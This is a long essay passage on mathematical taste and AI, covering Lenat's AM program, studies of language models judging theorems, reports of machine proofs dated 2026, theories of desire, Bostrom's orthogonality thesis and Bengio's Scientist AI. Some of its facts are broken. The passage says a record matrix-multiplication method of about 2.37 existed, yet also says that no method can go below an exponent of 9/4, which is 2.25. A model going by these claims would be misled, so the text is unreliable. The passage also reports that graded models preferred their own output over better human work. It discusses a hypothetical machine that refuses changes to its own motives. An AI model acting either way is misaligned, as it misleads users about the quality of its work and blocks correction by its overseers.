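At the end of the interview Patel asked Sutskever, who had contributed to several of the field's most influential systems, from the image-recognition program AlexNet to GPT-3, about research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Sutskever replied that he is guided by an aesthetic of how AI ought to be, which combines beauty, simplicity and elegance with the right kind of inspiration from the brain. Like Dirac, he leaves no room for ugliness. As an example of the right inspiration, he thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter, but its neurons probably do, because there are so many of them.

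He relies on this sense most when an experiment goes badly, because the data alone often don't show whether the idea is wrong or the program has a bug. A researcher who is confident that something like the idea has to work will keep looking for the bug.

How long a researcher should keep looking depends on how sure she is of the idea and how often bugs spoil experiments. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure, bugs spoil 30 per cent of experiments on correct ideas, and experiments on wrong ideas always fail. If bugs occur independently, she should be about 73 per cent sure after one failure, 45 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. Her taste therefore gives her a good reason to continue after the first failure, but not to ignore the third.

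Sutskever's record suggests that his initial confidence has often been justified, although the interview focused on ideas that succeeded, as Hadamard's examples did. Byrnes's theory also suggests a danger in working this way. Because it is unpleasant to think that a beautiful idea is wrong and a relief to think that there is a hidden bug, a researcher may find it much easier to keep imagining bugs.

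## Machines that prove theorems and machines that judge them, 1976 to 2026

Sutskever relies on taste to choose which ideas in AI deserve more work, but he could describe that taste only in general terms. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to write mathematical taste down as rules. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that looked for interesting concepts and conjectures. Its rules only ranked lines of exploration by how promising they looked. The program was given no problem to solve and could not prove anything.

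### Rules for what is interesting

AM started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. Each concept had a couple of dozen slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty. Each concept also had a "worth", a number between 0 and 1,000. The rules proposed tasks, such as looking for examples of a concept, and attached reasons to each. AM combined the ratings of the reasons into a priority and carried out the task with the highest priority.

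AM's route to prime numbers shows how this worked. Under one rule, if things fail a test ten times as often as they pass it, a looser test may be more interesting. AM found very few equal sets, so it loosened equality and got "has the same length as", a first step towards numbers. It then defined arithmetic, reaching multiplication in four ways, and gave multiplication a high worth because the four definitions agreed. Another rule was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, which for multiplication means splitting a number into factors. A third was to pick out whatever gives an operation its most extreme results, and the numbers with the fewest factors are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number breaks into primes in only one way. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had in 1742.

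AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat thought about 130 of them were reasonable to look at, including some two dozen that were significant. The rest were hopeless, such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. He counted two moments of insight in AM's work and about forty of stupid misdirection.

One of the insights concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat "knew" that primes were far more valuable and disliked seeing AM spend time on their opposites. But AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor into primes, and Lenat later learned that Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity.

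Lenat also tampered with the ranking, which makes AM one of the few direct tests of how much a program that explores needs one.

| Change to AM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Every starting concept has the same worth at first | Same main discoveries, about three times as slow |
| Every concept, old or new, keeps the same worth throughout | About five times as slow, and getting slower |
| AM picks at random from the 20 best tasks | About three times as slow |
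| AM never drops a task and picks at random from the whole list | At least a hundred times as slow |

So a rough ranking was nearly as good as a careful one, but without any ranking AM made almost no progress. Even in the last experiment, the list held only tasks that some rule had recommended. If Lenat had removed the rules altogether, AM would have done nothing, because the same rules generated the tasks and chose among them. The theorem prover Vampire can fall back on taking clauses in order of age, because its logic generates the clauses and its scores only choose among them.

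### Whose taste AM had

AM's work got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Its general rules about sets and operations gave little guidance about primes, and it could not write good new rules for the concepts it had defined. At times it kept applying composition, the operation of combining two operations, to itself, producing unwieldy operations that nobody could use. Lenat thought the trouble was that his rules were "compiled hindsight", distilled from what had worked for earlier mathematicians.

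One could object that AM had no taste except Lenat's. Lenat partly conceded this. He wrote that the rules and starting concepts in some sense "encode" AM's discoveries, and that an author who already knows about primes may unconsciously write rules that lead to them. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never found numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in their paper *AM*, complained that the program's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge how much of the work it did.

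Lenat later added in *EURISKO* that AM had benefited from the close fit between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which he had written its concepts. A Lisp program that tests whether two lists are equal checks that their first items match and then does the same for the rest. Deleting the check on the items leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length. A small random change to a mathematical idea written in Lisp therefore has a fair chance of producing another mathematical idea, so some of AM's apparent good judgement came from the notation. Critics of the frame problem made a similar point when they said that somebody had to pick sensible properties before the logic could work.

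The best evidence that AM made judgements of its own is that it picked out numbers with many divisors, which Lenat would not have chosen. But Lenat wrote the rules it used, and people often write rules whose consequences surprise them.

A program can also search for its own measure of interestingness. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions a system that Tsoukalas and colleagues built in 2025 to do this. A language model writes short scoring programs, the scores steer the exploration, and the system keeps and varies the scoring programs that lead to the best results. People can read the winning programs to see what they reward. Somebody still has to define "best results", and here the criterion was the production of concepts. According to *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), the search looks for measures that lead to the rediscovery of statements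 people have already written. If so, the system's designers don't write the measures themselves, but the taste of earlier mathematicians still determines which ones the system keeps.

### Asking people and models about contest problems

Language models may have picked up a sense of what is interesting from their training text. To find out, Mishra and colleagues asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate the interest and difficulty of problems from American school competitions on a scale from 0 to 100, after at least a minute's thought. They asked 12 language models to do the same, many times each.

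The models' average ratings agreed well with people's. The R² between them (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers split the people into two halves, the halves matched each other at 0.72, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as other people did. However, the test had only 18 problems, including the sum 28 + 13, which takes little taste to recognise as dull.

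The models seemed to judge how interesting a problem was by different standards from people's. The R² between interest and difficulty was 0.47 for a typical person, who found some hard problems boring and some easy ones charming, but 0.9 or more for the models trained to reason at length. Such a model could match people's average ratings well by rating hard problems as interesting, because the two go together fairly often. It would underrate Hardy's favourite proofs, which are short and simple.

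Models also missed the spread of human opinion. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 60 and 100, and a model rates it 60 three times. The averages are identical, but the model's ratings would have to move by 40, 0 and 40 points to match the people's, an average of about 27. By this measure, the two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the people. Only Mistral 7B, a small model, came close, at 12.4.

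This comparison is slightly unfair, since one person answering the same question twenty times would also vary less than a crowd. Pooling several models reduced the distance to about 9. This suggests that a research system that relies on one model to choose its problems risks applying the same taste everywhere.

### Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

In a November 2026 study, Gangloff used choices that mathematicians had already made instead of asking for ratings. Most of the study concerns Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a proof. Contributors to Mathlib list the main results at the top of each file, and Gangloff treated those lists as one record of what people find interesting. Others were whether a theorem appears on a curated list, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, and whether the library's notes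 give it a name, as with Fermat's little theorem.

Gangloff then measured features of each theorem that a computer can calculate as soon as the theorem is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on, the number of subfields the proof draws on, and how unlikely the statement is according to a language model. A standard statistical method gave each feature a weight, and a theorem's score is the weighted sum of its features.

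The table gives the chance that the score puts a main result higher than an ordinary theorem when both are drawn at random from the same subfield. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length compared with statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All the features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model that sees the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
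| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features therefore did slightly better than the language model, but they included facts about the proof, which the model had not been given. When the model was given the proof too, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on the curated lists. It was also an open model from 2024 with no training for this task, and it is far behind the best models of late 2026. More importantly, the two together did better than either alone, so each captured information that the other did not.

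The weights favour theorems with a long proof for a short statement, a tall chain of earlier results and a proof that draws on several subfields. The last of these resembles Poincaré's remark that valuable combinations connect facts people had thought unrelated. But a theorem scored lower if a language model assigned its statement a low probability. The weights describe a general tendency, and some of the most admired mathematics goes against it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes only a few lines.

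Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the prediction, so mathematicians evidently don't single out theorems simply for being useful. For definitions, however, later use was the best predictor of whether mathematicians would list one as a main definition (0.677). A definition's features predicted this poorly (0.609), and the language model did worse (0.549). Unlike a theorem, which can be worth having for what it contains, a definition gets its value from what people go on to do with it.

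That result is a problem for anyone hoping to automate taste, because choosing definitions may be the hardest part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that he knew to be true as soon as he conceived of it. Stating and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express.

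Gangloff's features also come too late to serve as Poincaré's filter, which works on ideas before anyone has proved them. In about 20,000 ordinary research papers, where Gangloff could not trace formal proofs, features of the statement alone scored 0.529 at identifying the results that authors mention in their introductions, hardly better than guessing, while the language model scored 0.669. In a test of telling a theorem from several close variants, the features were right 33 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for guessing, but this small gain did not carry over to new kinds of variant.

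### Shared and individual taste

Gangloff also asked how much of this taste people share. Suppose one mathematician gives a theorem's depth a weight of 0.8 and its novelty 0.6, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The average weight is 0.7 for both qualities, and each mathematician's weights differ from it by 0.1, in opposite directions. Gangloff calls that difference the person's taste.

Now let theorem A score 0.9 for depth and 0.5 for novelty, and theorem B 0.6 and 0.75.

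| Weights for depth and novelty | Theorem A | Theorem B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mathematician (0.8, 0.6) | 1.02 | 0.93 | A |
| Second mathematician (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.96 | B |
| Average (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.945 | A |

The average weights get the second mathematician's preference wrong on this pair, though they would get it right on most pairs where the difference is large. To measure the loss over all pairs, Gangloff compared how well the shared weights predict a group's choices with how well its own weights do, counting only the part above guessing. For the people who mark main results in Mathlib the figures were 0.758 and 0.783, so the shared part was

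(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%.

For curated lists it was 99 per cent, and for named theorems 98 per cent.

Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions, either in Mathlib or across about 30 categories of research papers, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists value similar things. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these differences were small compared with what authors shared. When Gangloff divided an author's papers in two and estimated the author's taste from each half, the estimates agreed four to six times as closely as they did for random papers from the same field.

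The 91 per cent is a share of what the features can predict, and a score of 0.783 leaves a lot unpredicted. It does not mean that mathematicians agree about 91 per cent of theorems, or that 91 per cent of taste is objective. It also leaves out any taste that depends on something other than those features, such as the idea behind a proof. That may be why Wells and others, who asked people directly about beauty, found much more disagreement.

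The agreement could also come from a common education. Gangloff tested this by applying the Mathlib weights to two other libraries, built by different people on different logical systems. In one of them, the weights predicted which theorems appear on the list of 100 almost as well as that library's own weights did (0.769 against 0.778), so they are less likely to reflect the habits of one project. But the people who built these libraries all learned much the same mathematics, as did the British and Chinese mathematicians who agreed about equations.

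### What machines proved in 2026

Machines began doing serious mathematics in 2026, which removed one argument that they did not need taste. In May OpenAI used a language model to disprove a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Anthropic's Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely by itself. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow (Baker, 2026, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*). Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote afterwards that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

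In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians had considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals 0) all lie on a single straight line, apart from some easily described exceptions. These zeros control how the primes are spread among the other numbers. AI proofs now also cover the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a whole family of such functions.

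Later that month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, an operation on square tables of numbers that computers perform constantly. The school method takes about n³ steps for two tables with n rows each. Over decades researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), describes the result as showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4 and that no method can achieve a lower one.

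Contrary to what Poincaré expected, machines have found combinations of ideas that mathematicians had missed for decades. In each case, however, a person had already chosen the question.

### Whether a liking for neatness misled people

An exponent of 2 would have been pleasingly simple. Each table has n² entries, so every method takes at least about n² steps, and an exponent of 2 would mean that multiplying two tables takes hardly more steps than reading them. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, reading takes 100 million steps, multiplying takes at least about a billion, the previous record method takes 3 billion, and the school method takes a trillion.

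The people who expected 2 had an ordinary reason as well as an aesthetic one, since the record had kept falling and nobody had found anything to stop it. So beauty may not be the only thing that misled them. The answer, 9/4, is also a fairly neat number, so it counts less against a preference for neatness than 2.3716 would have.

In the other results, the neater answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement of a given number of points has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid does. This was false, while the Riemann hypothesis, which was at least as neat, turned out to be true. *Mathematicians need to act*, by the blogger tasmin, describes another case, in which OpenAI's Astra proved that a "nonsofic" group exists. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and it is sofic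 if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. It would have been tidier if every group were sofic, but mathematicians don't automatically expect the tidy answer. For about 15 years most of them had believed, correctly, that some groups were not sofic.

Four famous cases can't show how reliable neatness is as a guide. Somebody would need to record what mathematicians expect the answers to many open problems to be, and how neat each possible answer seems, before machines settle them. Machines now produce proofs fast enough to make this experiment possible.

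A preference for neatness may do more harm when choosing methods. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, the physicist Orzel describes a talk by the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava about First Proof, a project in which mathematicians posted ten research problems whose proofs they had finished but not published. Entrants had a week to prove them with AI, and they proved about seven. Srivastava accepted that the AI proof of his own problem was correct, but one word he used for his reaction was "repulsed". He and his students had made one big jump by restating the problem in terms of a different kind of object, and the rest then seemed to follow inevitably. The AI proof was a string of valid steps, and he wondered why anyone would take many of them.

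Orzel wonders whether a need for elegance delays mathematicians in cases like this. Srivastava's problem is poor evidence for that, because he and his students had already found an elegant solution. Orzel's second example is better. An AI solved a problem of Erdős, which Orzel is fairly certain was number 1196, with some prompting from an undergraduate. There were two obvious ways to begin. Human mathematicians were attracted to the one that allowed some clever tricks early on, but the one that worked meant grinding through difficult, unexciting techniques.

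If Orzel remembers the talk correctly, taste misled people. Yet Srivastava found the finished proof more pleasing than the one for his own problem. An unattractive opening move can therefore lead to an attractive proof. This makes Hardy's criteria difficult to use during a search, because the beauty of a first step is weak evidence about the rest of the proof.

A reader of Orzel's essay suggested that people like elegant approaches because they are quick to try. Suppose an elegant approach has a 10 per cent chance of success and takes a week, while a laborious one has a 20 per cent chance and takes ten weeks. The elegant approach offers a 10 per cent chance of success per week of work and the laborious one only 2 per cent, so a mathematician should try the elegant one first. A machine that can test either in an hour should begin with the laborious one. On this view, the taste of the mathematicians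 who worked on Erdős's problem was reasonable because they took so long to test an approach.

A faster machine can use a cruder filter to choose which steps to try, but it still needs one. The number of possible proofs multiplies with every step, so if each step had two options, a machine that chose blindly and ran a million times as fast as a person could search only about 20 steps further.

### Whether the machines have taste

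Mathematicians disagree about whether these systems have taste. In June 2026, before the autumn's proofs, Burtsev, He and colleagues wrote in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI lacks taste, by which they meant a sense of where questions come from, what makes them timely and how they fit into a field. They also thought no AI had yet invented a radically new concept. They said that machines produced many conjectures, but that most were trivial, already known or false, and human experts had to pick out the good ones.

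Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, sees a contest between machines' huge knowledge and computing power and human intuition for beauty. He thinks language models are still very far from a useful sense of beauty, and that without one it is hard to find a way through the "vast ocean" of possible theorems. He is therefore hopeful that people will keep an advantage for many years.

Balázs wrote this in September, after the Navier–Stokes proof but before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It now looks wrong about finding proofs. Either the machines have something that serves the same purpose as a sense of beauty, or finding proofs does not require one. But his ocean consists of theorems that nobody has thought to ask about, and the famous proofs are little evidence of whether a machine can find its way among them.

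Models have probably absorbed some taste. They learn from papers, textbooks and reviews in which mathematicians say what they admire, and mathematicians mostly publish what they think worth publishing. The judge in Gangloff's study rated theorems as significant or not without training in the task, and its ratings came fairly close to mathematicians' choices. It did at least as well on papers that appeared after its release, so its ratings did not come merely from memorized famous papers. The disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture also used ideas from number theory that were all in the literature already, although nobody had combined them for this purpose.

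Reward then shapes how the models use this taste. If training rewards only correctness, a proof full of pointless detours can receive as much reward as an elegant one. That may be why the proof generated for Srivastava's problem was valid but repulsive. If so, the model may have had the information that mathematicians prefer a clear story, but no training that rewarded using it. One could check by asking the same model to rank the two proofs, or by rewarding proofs that mathematicians like.

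Machines can also acquire taste without human examples. In *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, the mathematician Brett Wick defines taste as a learned and partly unspoken forecast of which problems, definitions and directions will be fruitful. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It often sacrificed pieces for a lasting positional advantage, in ways that strong players had come to dismiss as unsound. Grandmasters said it had a style, and they changed how they played after studying its games.

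If taste is a forecast, as Wick says, AlphaZero's value function is a clear example of taste, even if the program feels no enjoyment. But a new definition in mathematics has no final result to correct the forecast, as a chess game does, and mathematicians may take decades to find out whether it was fruitful. Wick thinks that language models will produce "plausible, competent, tasteless mathematics all day long", and recommends that students use it to practise telling good mathematics from mediocre.

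The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to this kind of judgement outside mathematics. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) graded six recent models on tasks from the group's own work, by the standard the group expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

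These are the strongest models available to the public, so the weakness is current, but it may not last. It fits the idea that when models are trained on checkable answers, their ability to solve set problems improves faster than their ability to tell what matters in the result. Baker, whose post appeared two weeks before Balázs wrote his, expects AI to be as creative as the most creative living mathematicians pretty soon, and probably much more creative. He rejects the idea that human ingenuity has something special that machines can't have. His forecast is at least as plausible as the opposite one, given how quickly the same doubts about proofs became outdated.

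### What is left for people to decide

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks that people will keep a role in mathematics however good the machines become. All true theorems are equally true and most have no direct use, so their importance comes from the value that people give them. For a long time mathematicians could avoid discussing this, because anyone who proved a hard theorem had usually also done something that others considered important. Now that machines can supply proofs on demand, a hard theorem can be proved without anyone considering the result important. Braverman tells mathematicians to get used to changing their standards, just as appraisers could lower the price of gold without blame if somebody learned to make it cheaply.

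He also writes that a machine cannot decide what matters to "us". In one sense this must be right, because forecasting a choice is different from making it. Gangloff's weights can be used to forecast which theorems the curators will add to a list, but that forecast is a valuation, while the curators' choice is a value judgement made by a whole profession.

However, it protects less than Braverman suggests. AlphaZero changed what grandmasters admire without deciding it for them. If machines propose most of the problems, write most of the proofs and recommend which to read, mathematicians may still make the decisions but agree with the machines nearly every time. Braverman sees this danger and says people can be a credible point of reference only if many of them keep doing mathematics.

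Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, holds that the value of mathematics lies in human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were always by-products of the work. If he is right, Srivastava's complaint is about more than style, because an expert who is still asking why after reading a proof has not yet got the understanding he wanted from it. Rota, who explained beauty as enlightenment, would presumably have agreed.

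In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) calls it a fairy tale that mathematicians used to live for beauty and shared understanding. He says a mathematician could get a job by proving a new theorem before anyone else, but hardly by explaining an old one well, and few people apply for grants to find a more digestible proof. He describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction suggested by an AI model, because anyone else who asked the model would get the same answer. In his view, AI companies have only taken the existing culture to its extreme.

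Zibrowius has found a gap between what mathematicians say they value and what they have rewarded. His evidence concerns what institutions reward, and people often care about things that nobody pays them for. Von Neumann, Hadamard and Hardy were surely sincere about beauty. The gap still matters for machines, because a company that wants a model with mathematical taste has to give it examples or rewards. If the company takes them from hiring decisions and prizes, the model will learn to reach results first.

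## From 1994: whether a mind could be built without values of its own

Someone who chooses a machine's rewards could reward only accuracy, hoping for a machine that knows a great deal and wants nothing. Before engineers had much prospect of building such a mind, philosophers asked whether one was possible. They imagined creatures that lack something every human has, such as the ability to act or to enjoy things.

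### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson described one such species in *Mental Reality* (1994). The Weather Watchers perceive the weather, think about it and hope for sunshine, but they cannot act and have no tendency to try. Strawson was attacking the most widely held theory of desire. On that theory, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her one. The Weather Watchers are not disposed to do anything, but sunshine pleases them and rain disappoints them, so it seems natural to say that they want sunshine.

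A defender of the theory could call the Weather Watchers' hopes idle wishes. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, answers with the example of a man who has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is only water. His friend badly wants him to be right, and so wants the substance to be water, though nothing the friend does could make it so. This looks like a real desire, which makes the Weather Watchers' hopes easier to take seriously.

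Milligan explains that Strawson uses "action" to mean public behaviour, which excludes mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher can therefore estimate the chance of sun tomorrow, and its hopes presumably guide this thinking much as a farmer's would, by drawing its attention to a gap in the clouds. Weather Watchers cannot behave in Strawson's sense, but they still feel and value things.

Strawson thought that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure. In *Wanting and Affect*, Neil Roughley replies that Strawson is generalising from human beings, a mistake he had found in others. In Roughley's view, to want something is to set a standard, which one could express as "Let it be the case that the sun shines". Pleasure often follows when the world meets the standard, but it need not. An office cleaner who says he wants to empty the bin is probably not looking forward to it. Roughley therefore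 imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost all capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them.

These creatures still have a minimal valuation, since sorting days into those that meet a standard and those that don't is about the simplest ranking there is. It is less clear what directs their thinking. Roughley lists salience among the usual effects of wanting, because people notice whatever might help them get what they want. But he thinks a person could imagine a want without any of its usual effects, and a standard that never affects attention can't help a creature decide what to think about next. Belief is the one thing he thinks the Weather Watchers must keep, because nobody can want the sun to shine without some idea of what that would be.

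### Vulcans and Radioman

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers imagines Vulcans more extreme than the ones in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and they act, but they never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. As far as he knows, no human is like this. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

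A Vulcan would not eat good food for enjoyment, but she might devote her life to science because she judges it important, and that judgement would direct her thinking. She would therefore have values even though she lacks emotion. If Vulcans are possible, value judgements do not require feeling.

Philosophers disagree about whether Vulcans are possible. Kant once suggested that rational beings who felt no pleasure or displeasure would know all objects without being moved by any of them, because everything would be the same to them. This resembles Damasio's explanation of why EVR could list sensible options but not choose between them. Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things without feeling anything about them. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and argue that each can occur without the other.

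The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence for half of this, since rats deprived of the brain's reward system can still enjoy tastes. A Vulcan is the reverse case, because it wants things without liking them. Even if a rat sometimes wants food it does not enjoy, it can still enjoy other things. Chalmers goes further and holds that a creature incapable of enjoyment is possible, because he sees no principle that rules it out. This is a fair argument about possible minds, but it gives little reason to think a human brain could work that way.

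The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that without feeling nobody would have a good reason to do anything. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is simply disposed to turn on radios, and not in order to hear news or music. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan differs from Radioman because she does research for the sake of something she judges important. Smithies then asks what justifies that judgement, if not feeling. Chalmers points out that the same question arises for any belief, including beliefs about mathematics, and that evaluative beliefs are no worse off. His reply seems right, but it assumes that the Vulcan has evaluative beliefs.

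Vampire, which has no concept of worth, is more like Radioman than a Vulcan. It derives clauses because that is how it works. Chalmers imagines a similar case, "pure thinkers" who have rich thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He concedes that they would seem to want to think about mathematics, which is already a motive. He also considers thinkers without that desire, who have "just a brute disposition to think", but is not sure that they are possible.

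A theorem prover that always picks its oldest clause next shows that a system can simply be disposed to draw valid conclusions. Many people would hesitate to call this thinking, partly because nothing in the program distinguishes conclusions that matter from those that don't. If thinking requires that distinction, then any thinker must by definition value some conclusions more than others, and we can't use the imagined creatures to decide whether the definition is a good one.

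Philosophers' theories of desire also have different implications for whether machines can want things. AlphaGo picks moves that it estimates will win, so on the theory that Strawson attacked, it comes close to wanting to win, provided its estimates count as beliefs. On Strawson's own view, it wants nothing, because nothing pleases it. Timothy Schroeder holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward, so a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires. On his theory, many reinforcement learners may have them too.

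### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after orthogonal (perpendicular) lines, because a point can move along one without moving along the other. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

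Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, supports the claim with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

Suppose a planner forecasts that one plan would produce 900 paperclips and 10 stamps, and that a second would produce 200 paperclips and 700 stamps. A paperclip maker will choose the first plan and a stamp maker the second. They can agree on every forecast, so a better forecaster would be equally useful to either.

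The thesis also implies little about minds without goals, because it is about agents, which by definition pursue something. Bostrom claims that the goal can be almost anything, not that a mind can lack one. In the example, a planner with neither goal would still have its forecasts but no basis for choosing a plan or deciding what else to forecast.

People often take Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to mean more than he argued for. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, he argued only against a very strong relationship between intelligence and motivation, but others have used his thesis to suggest that we should expect almost none. Arbital's strong version lies between the two. It holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

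### Whether intelligence changes the goal

Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative in 2024, the obliqueness thesis. An oblique line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another. As the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises her view, an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Some values depend on the agent's concepts and have to change when it learns better ones.

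A chemist of the 1750s might have had the final goal of collecting as much phlogiston as possible. When she learned that phlogiston does not exist, she would have had to give up the goal or replace it. She could collect metals, which people had thought rich in phlogiston, or gases that burn, but she could not learn from chemistry which was closer to what she had wanted. Her new goal would depend on her intelligence, because she needed to learn chemistry to see the problem, but her intelligence would not determine which goal she chose. A comment on another essay, *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, adds that some goals don't fit into a world-model that is too simple. This is a sound objection to the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, but it only rules out complicated goals for simple minds, so a clever mind could still have a crude goal.

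*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but denies that a machine able to reflect on and improve itself is likely to keep a crude goal it picked up by accident in training. To keep making paperclips, the machine would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate goal after discovering why it wanted them, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence itself would have none of these disadvantages. The essay concludes that competition favours minds that increasingly want more intelligence for its own sake.

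The essay offers human beings as evidence. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and a desire for status, and from these they somehow came to build rockets, develop category theory and ruin their lives over chess. This fairly illustrates that goals can grow with understanding. But people also still want sugar and sex, as the essay acknowledges, so the same evidence shows that old goals can survive beside new ones.

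Many readers were unconvinced. One replied that the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form, is about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which minds competition would produce, and that competition obviously favours some goals. Another pointed out that he knows his own values are an accident of evolution and cares about them anyway, so a machine could care about paperclips in the same way. A third noted that "more intelligence" is not one goal, because there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to get better at. This last objection is especially damaging, because a mind that wanted only to be more intelligent would still need some way to choose what to be intelligent about.

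The argument also works only if the competition is long. Suppose one machine's resources grow by 10 per cent a year, while another's grow by 9.9 per cent because it keeps an odd goal. The first has only about 10 per cent more after 100 years, but about 9,000 times as much after 10,000 years. If the paperclip maker had gained control of everything in the first century, its slower growth would not matter. The essay accepts this as the strongest objection, but answers that a machine in sole control would still face hard problems, such as policing its own descendants, and would stay under pressure to become more intelligent. That pressure would give it a reason to improve its intelligence as a means to its goal, but not obviously a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

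One of the thesis's defenders suggested that intelligence might be hard to combine with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. A machine with this goal would have to keep the false belief from affecting the arithmetic it needed for its factories. So some final goals probably conflict with the epistemic values that any competent agent relies on, although the goal of making paperclips does not by itself.

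The two sides differ less than they appear to on whether a mind can lack values, because neither describes an intelligent agent with no goal. Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. Taylor thinks an agent's goals change as it learns, and according to the 2026 essay they tend towards intelligence itself. Anyone who wants a mind without goals therefore has to build something that is not an agent.

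### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict events without trying to bring any about, and one of its uses would be to help researchers build still more capable systems safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design with three stages.

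The first stage prepares the training data. An ordinary language model learns from text as it stands, so it may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it, such as avoiding death or pleasing a reader. Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who claimed what, where and when. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record would include the company's claim and its date, but leave open whether the claim is true. Only information such as direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements would be entered as fact.

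The difference can be large. Suppose 70 per cent of such products are safe, and companies announce that a product is safe 95 per cent of the time when it is and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. After the announcement, the probability that the product is safe is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73.

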